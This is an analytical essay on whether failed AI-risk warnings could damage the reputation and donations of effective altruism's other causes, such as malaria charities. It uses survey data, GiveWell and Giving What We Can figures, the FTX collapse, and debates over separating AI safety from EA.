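Viskupič and Wiltse suggest that the flu vaccine was protected by its long history. That fits the worked example, in which a recommendation with its own record loses less credibility. But they ran the experiment in April 2024, more than three years after the dispute began, when nearly all voters must already have known about COVID-19 vaccines. Anyone whose distrust had already spread to the flu vaccine would have been just as distrustful in the control group. The experiment shows only that mentioning a controversial product did no obvious further harm, and with so few participants it could have missed a moderate effect.

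### Do donors behave the same way?

Charities should be especially vulnerable to one another's reputations because donors rarely see what their money achieves. *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) studied 3,120 charities from 1993 to 2008. The website Charity Navigator rates charities and shows visitors a group of rated peers. The study found that this created a collective reputation, which affected donations to the charities in the group. This is unusually direct evidence that reputational spillover can affect donations, but it concerns ordinary differences in ratings rather than a scandal or failed prediction.

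Donors also have to know about the connection. *Reputation spillover effects from grant‐providing institutions* describes an experiment in which a foundation's grant to a nonprofit affected people's intention to support the nonprofit only if they knew who had provided the money. A grant from a well-known government department had no such effect. A bed-net charity could therefore take money from a funder of AI safety work for years without harm to its reputation, until a newspaper reported the connection.

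The Oxfam scandal of 2018, over aid workers who had paid for sex in Haiti, involved serious misconduct, as did the fraud at FTX. Even if donations to other international aid charities fell much more than donations to, say, animal shelters after the news broke, we could learn little from this about how donors react when someone makes a wrong prediction.

### The campaigners who seem to have got away with it

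In the 2023 discussion that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh started about AI warnings coming too soon, one participant doubted that failed predictions do much harm, citing the anti-nuclear and climate movements. Many people still took the climate movement seriously although the worst effects that campaigners had predicted, such as mass starvation, had not come. Another participant added the campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Its supporters' specific predictions about what would happen if the United States repealed its rules had proved almost entirely wrong, but this participant had never seen the campaigners suffer for it or anyone change their mind about related issues as a result.

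The first participant called this a casual impression and asked for a systematic history. The examples are movements that people still remember and respect, and such movements would come to mind whether or not failed predictions usually damage reputations. Movements that lost their audience after a failed prediction would be evidence of damage, but they are harder to think of because they lost their audience. A fair test would start with a list of dated predictions, including those by forgotten groups, and then track what happened to the people who made them.

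Several of the examples were not clear failures either. Most anti-nuclear campaigners gave no date for the disasters they warned of. The world has warmed, and many of the worst climate forecasts are for later this century. Net neutrality is the best example of a failed warning, because the federal rules disappeared in 2018 and the internet kept working. But California passed its own law the same year, so campaigners can say that the states prevented the damage.

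These movements also had mostly one cause each. If climate campaigners kept their supporters after an exaggerated forecast, that shows people can forgive those who made it, but not whether they would still have trusted an unrelated cause under the same name. *The Population Bomb* (1968) is a less encouraging case. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Its author, Paul Ehrlich, remained a prominent scientist, but opponents of environmental regulation still use the book against climate scientists who had nothing to do with it. The book may have hurt those scientists' reputations more than Ehrlich's, at least among people who already disliked them.

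Examples of movements that survived a failed prediction are still some evidence, because they should be much harder to find if such failures regularly destroyed a movement and everything near it. The examples also fit the retraction studies fairly well, in which honest mistakes did no measurable harm, on average, to other people's work.

### A mistake or a deception?

A failed AI warning would be an honest mistake if the people who gave it believed it, had reasons for it and stated the odds. But an audience that thinks they exaggerated for money or attention will react as scientists do to fraud. In the retraction studies, fraud did roughly twice as much harm to an author's other work as honest mistakes did, and neighbouring papers suffered an average loss only after fraud.

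French critics in 2009 said the authorities had exaggerated, not that they had made a reasonable estimate and been unlucky. Ioan Marc Jones already makes the same accusation about AI warnings. It is easier to believe of a chief executive who sells AI than of an academic who doesn't, but the public may not keep track of who said what.

Deliberate exaggeration would make the accusation true. Suppose one person privately puts the risk at 2% but says 20% to be heard, and another says 20% and means it. If nothing happens and both private estimates become public, the second person will only have been wrong or unlucky, but the first will have given the public a good reason to doubt everyone who reasons and speaks in the same way, including people who work on other causes.

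## How exposed is effective altruism, judging by surveys and the FTX collapse?

Very few people know enough about effective altruism to connect a failed AI warning with a bed-net charity. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also surveys the movement's members, showed about 5,600 US adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. It estimates that 12% of American adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but that 8% would claim to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term it had made up.

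The researchers then asked people who picked effective altruism whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it briefly. Answers that alluded to the movement's ideas met a permissive standard. Answers met a stringent standard if they clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement, including its disgraced figures. Definitions pasted from the internet didn't count. About 1–2% of adults met the permissive standard, and 1% or fewer met the stringent one.

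Far more people said they had heard of OpenAI (62%) than of GiveWell (6%) or 80,000 Hours (about 1%). OpenAI's figure was almost as high as that of Doctors Without Borders. Nobody checked whether the people who claimed to know GiveWell really did. More people claimed to know a term that doesn't exist than claimed to know GiveWell, so GiveWell's true figure is probably below 6%.

Someone who decides in a few years that the AI warnings were nonsense is therefore much more likely to think of OpenAI than of malaria nets. Some press coverage in late 2026 also linked the warnings to AI companies. Jacob Coxon's warning was reported as a resignation from Anthropic, and a headline about Paul Christiano's warning called him an OpenAI board member. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2025, but hardly any of them learned the movement's name during that time.

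These surveys predate September 2026, when the Defense Department's post and a series of explanatory articles linked the movement to the warnings. Rethink Priorities planned another wave for later in 2025, also too early to measure any effect. Awareness has probably risen since, though perhaps not by much. The FTX scandal kept the movement in the news for months, yet more than two years later awareness was still only 1–2%.

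A national poll is also a poor guide to donations because it reaches so few donors. GiveWell had a little over 35,000 donors in 2025. Even if all of them were American, a random sample of 5,600 adults would include fewer than one of them on average. The people who actually knew of effective altruism were more often male, aged 25 to 45, well paid and highly educated. According to GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (August 2023), its fundraising has always depended heavily on a few large donors, and many of its larger donors work in technology. Such people may well follow AI forecasts and know that the forecasters and the charity evaluators belong to the same movement.

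### Who noticed FTX?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted effective altruism, and people in the movement expected the FTX Foundation to become one of its biggest funders. The collapse gives some idea of how far distrust spreads from one famous effective altruist to others in the movement, although it had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

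Few members of the general public connected effective altruism with FTX in early surveys. West (2023) collected these surveys in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* and reported that about 99% of Americans who knew of the movement did not mention FTX. Of the 233 university students in one survey who had heard of effective altruism, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or its founder. One reader objected that these figures would miss many people whose opinion had fallen, because the researchers had asked students what the term meant and where they first heard it, but not whether they had concerns.

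People who knew of both FTX and effective altruism thought less of the movement than people who knew only of effective altruism. Among respondents to the 2025 survey who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Surveys from early 2023 had found a difference in the same direction, so it had not disappeared after two years. But the share of adults who had heard of FTX had fallen to 16%, from 19% about half a year earlier.

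The difference between 4.4 and 5.6 depends on few answers, because a sample of 5,600 would contain at most about a hundred people who really knew of the movement. The difference also doesn't show that FTX caused the lower ratings. People who had heard of FTX may follow the news more closely and have read other criticism, and the stringent standard included people who knew the movement only through its scandals. Overall, 65–70% of those who knew of effective altruism still viewed it favourably.

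### The members took it hardest

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 people in the movement about FTX and found that average satisfaction with the community had dropped by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities later found that, of the 951 people with ratings from before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied. Two-thirds of the ratings that fell did so by a single point.

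West concluded that the FTX collapse had not affected attitudes very much overall. Several readers disagreed, and their argument was stronger. People who are deeply unhappy with a movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so average scores on this kind of scale rarely fall below about seven. A half-point change is therefore large relative to the range that averages usually cover.

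Members gave some of the earlier ratings from memory, which could have exaggerated the fall. People who rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average just after the collapse remembered it as 6.9 a year later, an error about as large as the fall. But the main survey opened before the news broke, and people who answered later gave lower ratings at every level of involvement, so the fall was probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

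In the December survey, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to publicly associate with effective altruism. More than half had new concerns about its central organisations. Only 25% had new concerns about its principles or philosophy, while 66% said they had none.

If a forecast of AI catastrophe failed, the share of members who doubt the principles could be well above 25%, because the failure would cast doubt on the movement's reasoning. After FTX, a member could decide that Bankman-Fried was dishonest without doubting that malaria nets are a good use of money or that small chances of disaster deserve attention.

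Members who gave more priority to global poverty and mental health were more concerned than those who favoured AI and other long-term risks, on every question about concerns. They were also more likely to say they would stop publicly associating with the movement. If an AI warning fails, supporters of global health may again be the first to distance themselves, and may also complain that AI was never their cause.

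For *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers followed up with 398 people between December 2023 and January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the FTX collapse. Among those who explained why they were dissatisfied, 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or long-term thinking as a very important reason, slightly more than the 13% who named FTX. This focus was thus already causing dissatisfaction before the date given in any prominent AI warning had arrived.

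These members changed how they talked about EA more than how they acted. While 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects, 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Only 2.5%, or about ten people, said they had stopped donating. People who had left EA would rarely have seen the survey, so the true losses must have been larger.

### From feelings to behaviour

In October 2023 an anonymous analyst looked at what people had done since the collapse rather than what they said about it. *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* (2023) found a clear deterioration across a wide range of measures:

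- The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month before the collapse. Afterwards it lost 153 a month.
- EA Funds, which collects donations under the movement's name, had more donors each month than a year earlier from its founding in 2017 until December 2022. By September 2023 it had about 20% fewer than a year before.
- Donors usually rush to give at the end of the year. Over the previous five years, EA Funds had averaged 36% more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 it had only 6% more.
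- New pledges to Giving What We Can were down by about 70%.

The timing is hard to dismiss, especially the absence of a December rush, but two organisations replied with other explanations. 80,000 Hours had seen several of its own measures dip in the first half of 2023 and recover by the third quarter. It had spent very little on marketing at the end of 2022, and the preceding months had been unusually good.

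Luke Freeman, who then led Giving What We Can, thought that FTX had done much more damage than most people in the movement recognised, but that the analysis overstated the damage. During the crisis, the board of Giving What We Can's parent charity had told it to pause its year-end campaigns for legal reasons. Falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had also been shrinking large gifts since early 2022. Even so, the daily number of new pledgers and donors dropped sharply in mid-November. Freeman worried most about existing supporters, who had become less willing to recommend the pledge.

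The analyst expected things to get worse because Bankman-Fried's trial and planned books and films would introduce new people to the movement through a fraud. But pledges began to recover in 2024.

### Did the causes lose money?

Donations to GiveWell and pledges to Giving What We Can show whether the damage reached the causes. GiveWell's years run from February to January, and the figures separate Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) from all other donors.

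| Year | GiveWell: all other donors | GiveWell: Open Philanthropy | New 10% Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $146m | about $100m | 1,043 |
| 2021 | $261m, including one gift of $53m | $300m | 1,231 |
| 2022 | $253m | $350m | 1,520 |
| 2023 | $255m | $100m | 584 |
| 2024 | $307m | $108m | 790 |
| 2025 | $516m | $100m | 24% more than in 2024 |

Giving What We Can counted 62% fewer new pledges in 2023 than in 2022, but 2022 was a record year, helped by publicity for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Pledges had also fallen by nearly half between 2016 and 2019, from 979 to 533, before most people had heard of FTX. *GWWC’s 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, which puts the 2024 total nearer 900, links the later improvement to a new strategy of concentrating on pledges. Even after the 24% growth reported in Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, the yearly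 number remained well below its peak.

Giving What We Can estimates that each new pledge leads to about $15,000 of effective giving that would not have happened without its work. If FTX caused the entire drop of 936 pledges between 2022 and 2023, that year's shortfall would eventually cost charities about $14 million. The loss due to FTX is probably smaller, since the paused campaigns and the weak economy could also have reduced pledges.

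The total GiveWell raised fell from $603 million in 2022 to $355 million in 2023, which GiveWell attributes to Open Philanthropy giving $250 million less. Other donors together gave $2 million more. GiveWell is a clearer test of trust than most organisations in the movement because it had little FTX money to lose. GiveWell's *Assorted updates* records a single FTX-linked grant of $1.5 million, which it planned to return.

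Although the total held steady, donations from new donors fell by half, from $41.2 million in 2022 to $20.5 million, while those from returning donors rose 13%. The research on umbrella brands suggested the opposite, that existing customers would react most. One commenter on *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023* would not have predicted that FTX would affect GiveWell's new donors much, but thought it might have played a part.

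If FTX caused the whole shortfall in money from new donors, it cost GiveWell about $21 million in 2023, or 8% of what donors other than Open Philanthropy had given the year before. At roughly $4,100 a life, that money would have saved about 5,000 people. This is a rough estimate of a bad case, because the drop has other possible explanations. In late 2021, GiveWell announced that it would hold some donations over for later years. Some donors held back as a result, and some later said they were giving more in 2022 because GiveWell was short of money again. That would have raised giving in 2022 and made the drop in 2023 look larger.

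Other charities were struggling as well. Total American giving fell by 10.5% after inflation in 2022, according to *Wise Giving Wednesday*, and by another 2.1% in 2023. The rating site Charity Navigator had its first fall in visitors for ten years in 2023. Without adjusting for inflation, American giving rose by 1.9% that year, and GiveWell's donations from everyone except Open Philanthropy rose by about 1%. A large loss specific to effective altruism therefore seems unlikely, although GiveWell had been growing much faster than the average charity and had expected that to continue. The $255 million was near the bottom of its forecast range.

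Money from new donors to GiveWell fell by a further 14% in 2024, while returning donors gave 29% more, according to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*. These figures could reflect a lasting reluctance among newcomers or a general decline in charity. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) announced a record $616 million, with returning donors giving 77% more than the year before. Governments had cut foreign aid, and GiveWell funded urgent replacements for some of the lost programmes. The extra donations this emergency brought in could have hidden a considerable loss of trust.

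The figures for animal charities are patchier but show no collapse. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* tracked $259.6 million of spending on farmed-animal advocacy in 2024, about 30% more than in 2021, or roughly 9% growth a year. Farmed Animal Funders, using a different method, had estimated growth of at least 10% a year before that. Two surveys three years apart could easily miss a bad 2023 followed by a good 2024. Also, many donors to these groups have probably never heard of effective altruism.

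Animal Charity Evaluators is closer to the movement, since it recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends health charities. Its *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* reports that the group influenced at least $12.3 million of donations in the year to March 2025, its best result so far, compared with an average of about $9 million a year over the previous five and a quarter years. The group has changed both its estimating method and its financial year since 2021, so the figures can't show what happened in the months after FTX collapsed.

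The most telling comparison is between EA Funds, which carries the movement's name, and GiveWell, which many of its donors may not connect with the movement. Donations to EA Funds were 23% lower in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022, while GiveWell's donations from everyone except Open Philanthropy held steady over roughly the same period. One would expect this if distrust attached mainly to the name, though the two groups of donors differ in other ways and a few large gifts can move the totals. The pattern also fits West's guess in June 2023 that FTX had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes but had done mild to moderate harm to fundraising for the movement itself.

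### A fraud is not a forecast

FTX did the most damage among people who knew effective altruism well. Most Americans never connected the two, a few students did, and almost half of the movement's members became less satisfied with it. The surveys hardly cover officials, journalists and AI researchers, who fall between the public and the members. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but suspected that they overestimated how much outsiders cared. Officials, journalists and AI researchers could do the most harm after a failed AI warning, because they know who gave it and have no particular loyalty to the movement.

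FTX was probably more damaging in one respect than a failed AI warning would be, because it involved a crime. The retraction studies found that scientists punish fraud more heavily than honest error, and FTX had victims who lost their savings. Several other controversies, including one over sexual misconduct by a prominent effective altruist, followed within months and made the damage worse. But a few people at one company committed the fraud. Effective altruists couldn't blame a failed AI warning on such a small group, because many of the movement's leading figures and organisations have publicly backed the concern about AI.

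The collapse was also sudden enough, with the news breaking over about ten days, for analysts to compare the months before and after. An AI warning will probably not fail at such a clear moment. If GiveWell lost 3% of its potential new donors each year, the loss would add up, but nobody could distinguish it from the ordinary swings in GiveWell's income.

The FTX collapse reduced effective altruism's funding as well as trust in it. After the FTX Foundation closed, there was less money for outreach, and that alone would have meant fewer subscribers and pledges. If AI warnings appeared to fail, funding could fall or rise. If AI stalled and technology shares crashed, many large donors would have less to give, and it would be hard to tell how much of any drop in donations was due to their losses and how much to disappointment. If AI became very powerful without a catastrophe, which now looks like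 the more likely way for the warnings to appear to fail, the same donors could become much richer. Donations to malaria charities might then rise even as trust in the people recommending those charities fell.

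## Can each cause keep a reputation of its own?

After FTX collapsed, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about as much as before to GiveWell but less to EA Funds, which carries the movement's name. If the difference came from the names, having its own name, experts and supporters could protect a cause from the effects of a failed AI warning.

Global health has all three. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in 2025, and it did so under its own name rather than as a branch of effective altruism. Most of the field's experts and money are also outside the movement. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) put effective altruists' spending on global health and development at $400 million in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on health aid alone. The movement's share was under 0.6%. Even if nobody believed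 effective altruists about anything, health ministries and aid agencies would still have their own reasons to buy bed nets.

Even a harsh critic of effective altruism can respect the evidence for its oldest cause. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, attacks the movement over the FTX fraud, Anthropic's stock market listing and the existential risks that Anthropic warns investors about. But Scharpf, a development economist who helped to study malaria-net programmes in Africa as a student, defends the trials. She objects to effective altruists taking credit for them. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered such trials years before the movement existed, and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2019.

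This protects the reputation of nets more than GiveWell's. Scharpf accuses the movement's early evaluators of repackaging economists' findings for technology donors. A reader who agrees would still trust nets but might stop trusting the people who compare net charities with other charities. Donors who haven't read the trials need someone to make that comparison, so they could stop giving even if nets keep their good reputation.

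### What people like before anything goes wrong

Rethink Priorities ran three online pilot studies of how the public responds to the movement's names and causes.

| Participants | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 US adults | Eight causes without their names, each described in either a moderate or a more controversial way | Controversial descriptions were generally less popular. The difference was large for factory farming and digital minds, but absent for pandemics and climate change |
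| About 2,100 US adults | Nine ideas, including effective altruism, shown as a name, a description or both | Longtermism did badly in every form. "Effective giving" did well as a bare name but less well against the others once people saw descriptions |
| About 1,200 UK adults | Names and descriptions of both causes and broader ideas | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction came top. Effective altruism, effective giving and climate action were slightly lower, and longtermism was far behind |

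Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future, perhaps thousands of years away, is a key moral priority. It was the least popular item among British adults, and Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of them would choose the next least popular, effective giving, over it. A new name would probably not solve this, because Americans also disliked the description when they saw it without the word. "Effective altruism" had a milder problem in the American study, where many people who saw only the name gave it a neutral rating, probably because they didn't know what it meant.

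These results support separation to some extent. AI safety can be popular without the movement's name, and may do slightly better without it. The results also suggest that people in the movement should be wary of their instincts about branding. Before the results came out, the researchers posted six questions about them on Manifold, a prediction site. The forecasts were wrong on four, including one that gave a 72% chance that British people would like effective giving more than AI safety.

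But the participants said how much they liked AI safety without having learned of any failed prediction. Their answers don't show how much they would like it after a predicted date for catastrophe passed without one, or whether they would then think less of malaria charities. The list shown to the British participants also had AI safety and effective altruism as separate items. They would have to know that many of the same people are behind both for their opinion of one to affect their opinion of the other.

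The first study's descriptions of AI work were also vaguer than the warnings of autumn 2026. The moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, an aim that nothing in 2027 could prove wrong. The controversial one mentioned a possible threat of extinction but gave no date or probability. Rethink Priorities also cautions that the samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences and that other descriptions might give other results.

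### New names, new funds, new conferences

Some separation is legal and financial. Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell and became an independent organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2017. The two now have separate staff, finances and governing bodies, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell also takes no more than 20% of its running costs from Coefficient Giving and that funder's main donors. This cap limits how far GiveWell's operations depend on a funder of AI safety, but it does not cover the much larger sums that Coefficient Giving gives to the charities GiveWell recommends.

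Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons. The organisation had worked mainly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna but now advised many donors. People confused it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" also fitted less well, because the organisation no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, as it had in its early years. Distancing itself from effective altruism was not among the stated reasons.

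Ten months later, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. In the same answer, he endorsed the movement's goal and said that Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The official explanation is plausible, since the organisation had raised over $100 million from other donors in 2024, before it changed its name. But it probably also welcomed a name that sounded less like the movement.

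The new name did little to change how journalists described the organisation. On the day of the announcement, Vox's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025) called it "inescapably associated" with effective altruism. People who first hear of Coefficient Giving in 2028 may be less likely to connect it with the movement.

Coefficient Giving (2025) turned its programmes into separate funds that outside donors can join. When it announced the change, a dozen partners had already committed over $125 million to its Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works on lead poisoning. Donors to that fund don't need to have any opinion about AI safety. If the AI warnings seem to fail, they can keep funding work on lead without having to defend the organisation's other grants.

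In March 2023, Berger had also brought together eight people from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and an Oxford research institute to discuss whether the movement should recruit for particular causes instead of for effective altruism. On their survey's scale, 5 meant keeping the current balance and 10 meant framing all outreach around causes. All but one answered between 6 and 8, and the other answered 3.

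They agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about AI or existential risk, at least as an experiment, but keep running general conferences. They also agreed that nobody should abandon the term "effective altruism". Three of the eight favored renaming the movement's online forum. The group met only twice and made no decisions, and its members were thinking as much about the damage from FTX as about AI. Their discussions show that some of the movement's most influential people wanted more separation, but hardly any of them wanted a complete break.

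### Should AI safety have its own movement?

William MacAskill, who was in that group, publicly argued for a split a few months later. The former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group had complained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that student groups were persuading newcomers to believe in AI risk before they had thought it through. MacAskill replied that AI safety was now big enough that it "should have its own movement, separate from EA".

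Part of the reasoning was that global health and farm animal welfare had their own movements before effective altruists arrived, as did pandemic preparedness to some extent. AI safety had developed more within effective altruism, so people who cared about it had few other places to go. MacAskill feared that AI would "end up eating EA", and thought this would be a major loss even though he was very worried about AI and wanted more resources for it. Effective altruism would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case for it proved wrong in important ways.

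That last possibility connects this argument to the worry about failed warnings. If the case for AI safety collapses, the movement will still need people who can credibly ask what to work on instead. A movement that had become mostly about AI would have lost both its main cause and the people who cared about the alternatives.

Tom Barnes reached a similar conclusion that September. Barnes wanted AI safety to expand among machine-learning researchers and effective altruism to expand into other causes, instead of the two growing into each other. Ideally, effective altruists would be one group of contributors to an AI safety field that doesn't depend on them, as they already are in global health. Barnes called this rough speculation. One reader compared the movement to a university, where people learn what they need and then leave. On this view, a separate AI safety field would be a success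 for the movement, which would still have a purpose afterward.

One person who answered MacAskill defended a single general movement, arguing that if people come to AI safety through its principles, it makes no sense to push their work outside it. This person also thought the movement should embrace the fact that it noticed the danger from AI early, as evidence in its favour. Someone else suggested separate AI conferences and student groups, which would at first involve many of the same people as the movement's own. A third person worried that this would reduce intellectual diversity, because people who disagreed about priorities would meet less often.

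The fullest defence of a shared movement is *General support for “General EA”*, by an organiser of the movement's New York group. The organiser thinks no available name would be clearly better and any accurate one would annoy people, because a movement that evaluates altruism will always offend those who score badly. A shared movement also lets people hedge. The organiser cares most about AI and global health and doubts that animal suffering matters as much as human wellbeing, but is glad to support animal advocates in case that doubt is wrong.

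The organiser also says openly that global health work gives the movement legitimacy, which benefits more speculative causes such as preventing human extinction. This is the umbrella-brand argument, made by someone who promotes the brand. It weakens the organiser's other claim that belonging to one movement doesn't directly harm any cause because people can still choose where they give. If the good reputation of malaria nets makes AI warnings more believable, a failed warning could make the nets' advocates less believable. The organiser blamed the movement's bad publicity up to 2023 on the actions of a few individuals, but that explanation would not apply to a failed AI forecast.

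By 2025, MacAskill's emphasis had changed. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) observed that AI safety had become its own field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. He disagreed both with people who concluded that the movement would fade away and with those who wanted it to return to global health and animals. He proposed that effective altruists work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected questions such as the rights of AI systems, the use of AI to stage coups, and the governance of space. These would add to the existing causes, and might take up about half of the movement's online public debate.

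This contradicts the 2023 comment less than it seems to. Technical AI safety work would still be done elsewhere, and effective altruists would work on problems that few others took seriously, as they had in 2015. But it would increase the reputational risk. A movement that devotes half its public debate to life after AGI will look foolish if AGI doesn't come, even if other people gave all the failed warnings. MacAskill's caveats will help only if outsiders hear them. He saw a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would take more than ten years, wanted a movement that could cope with this, and said his own focus should be reassessed after five years.

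MacAskill also objected to thinking about reputation in this way. He argued that after FTX, leading effective altruists adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for the brand when they should have asked what was true and important. In his view, this made the movement duller without improving the brand. He also argued that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so further controversy harms them less than it used to.

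That argument is persuasive for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has to use the name anyway, but less so for a charity that buys bed nets. The charity isn't controversial yet, so it still has a reputation to lose, and people at other organizations decide how much controversy is worth accepting.

### The money between the causes

The different causes share a funder, as anyone who looks it up will quickly find. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its main donors would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028. That includes $1 billion for 2026, which they had already raised from the $175 million first announced. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving also gave $36 million to Redwood Research. Its head, Buck Shlegeris, is among the people whose warnings can be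 checked in November 2027.

The new commitment averages $1.5 billion a year. GiveWell's other donors gave $516 million in 2025, so if they give the same amount each year, one funder will supply about three-quarters of the money. Using a different name won't influence that funder, because it knows exactly how the causes are connected. Most of GiveWell's income therefore depends on what a few well-informed people conclude if the AI warnings fail. They might lose confidence in their own methods, but they might also move money from AI to malaria nets. Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance, how neglected they are and how much good more money would do, and AI safety would score lower.

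In October 2026, Coefficient Giving made a commitment that tied the causes together more visibly. It invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will now normally donate any shares it receives from these investments directly to the foundation, which has raised over $1.1 billion for bed nets. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent by ensuring that neither it nor its main donors have a financial interest in the companies.

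The arrangement protects the reputation of the AI work by giving the shares to a malaria charity. The foundation warns that the gift is of uncertain value and will produce no cash for some time. If one of the companies later caused a scandal, a newspaper could truthfully report that a bed-net charity owned part of it or was going to. The charity may well be right to accept the shares, since they could pay for a great many nets, but doing so links it more closely to AI.

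AI also affects the timing of global health grants. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, describes Coefficient Giving's increased spending on global health as a temporary surge meant mainly to prepare for billions of dollars in new donations. Much of that money would come from people who grew rich from AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The same fund has a separate call for proposals on global health "in an Era of Transformative AI". If AI shares fell sharply or AGI turned out to be far away, some of these plans would look mistaken even though the bed nets and vaccines still worked.

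Writers have traced such connections for years. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists instead of distant strangers, and notes that the fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the FTX fraud. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political funders, traces Coefficient Giving to GiveWell and complains that the announcement of its new name omitted a related nonprofit that Tuna had formed. A French review's *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) introduces effective altruism as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution, so readers who meet the movement this way learn about AI first.

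How much this matters depends on how many donors notice, and very few Americans can say what effective altruism is. Separate names probably protect a cause among ordinary donors most of the time. They protect it least when it is suddenly in the news, which is also when a failed warning would do the most damage.

### When distance looks like deceit

Separation can make matters worse if people discover a connection that someone seems to have hidden, because deception does more damage than an honest mistake, as the retraction studies found. A malaria charity that openly takes money from a funder of AI safety might face awkward questions after a failed warning. If it had denied or disguised the connection, people would accuse the charity itself of dishonesty.

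Some leading effective altruists have admitted to a related problem. Six of the eight people in the 2023 working group agreed that a significant fraction of the movement's outreach problematically understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it. The former Columbia president described an introductory course that began with effective charities and animals and moved on to the end of the world and AI. This description was deliberately exaggerated and concerned one group of universities. But someone who joined such a course to learn about charity, and later felt that the organisers had wanted an AI researcher all along, would have reason to believe critics who call the movement a bait and switch.

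A global health organisation that wants a separate reputation should therefore be separate in practice. It can decline to recruit people for AI work, publish its funders, and explain its recommendations without relying on the movement's wider arguments. Coefficient Giving has been fairly open about its connections. It lists its AI work alongside its work on lead exposure and farm animal welfare, and Berger answers questions about effective altruism directly.

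Someone who works on AI safety can reasonably leave effective altruism out of an introduction, because most listeners don't need the history. But some people also disparage the movement to show that they are not part of it. Listeners who know that the speaker's ideas, colleagues or funding came from effective altruists may think less of the speaker's work too. The disparagement also hurts organisations such as Giving What We Can, which depend on the movement's good reputation to find people who will pledge money to malaria charities.

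Surveys after FTX suggest that global health supporters might be the ones who leave, and they have plenty of other organisations to join. Their leaving could make the original problem worse, because each departure makes the movement look a little more like an AI movement, both to the public and to others deciding whether to stay. One commenter on Barnes's post had met global health people at the movement's conferences who were no longer sure the movement was for them. Another had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending, and learned that about 10% of the participants would focus on global health.

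A split would also make it harder for people and ideas to move between causes. The New York organiser hoped to become a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières until an injury ended that plan, and later came to think AI was the most important thing to work on. People who want AI work to stay close to effective altruism argue that AI safety still needs recruits like this, because it is unclear what should be done and the answer will keep changing. An AI field that hires mainly for technical skill might be slower to notice that it was working on the wrong problem, and less interested in how AI will affect animals or the poor.

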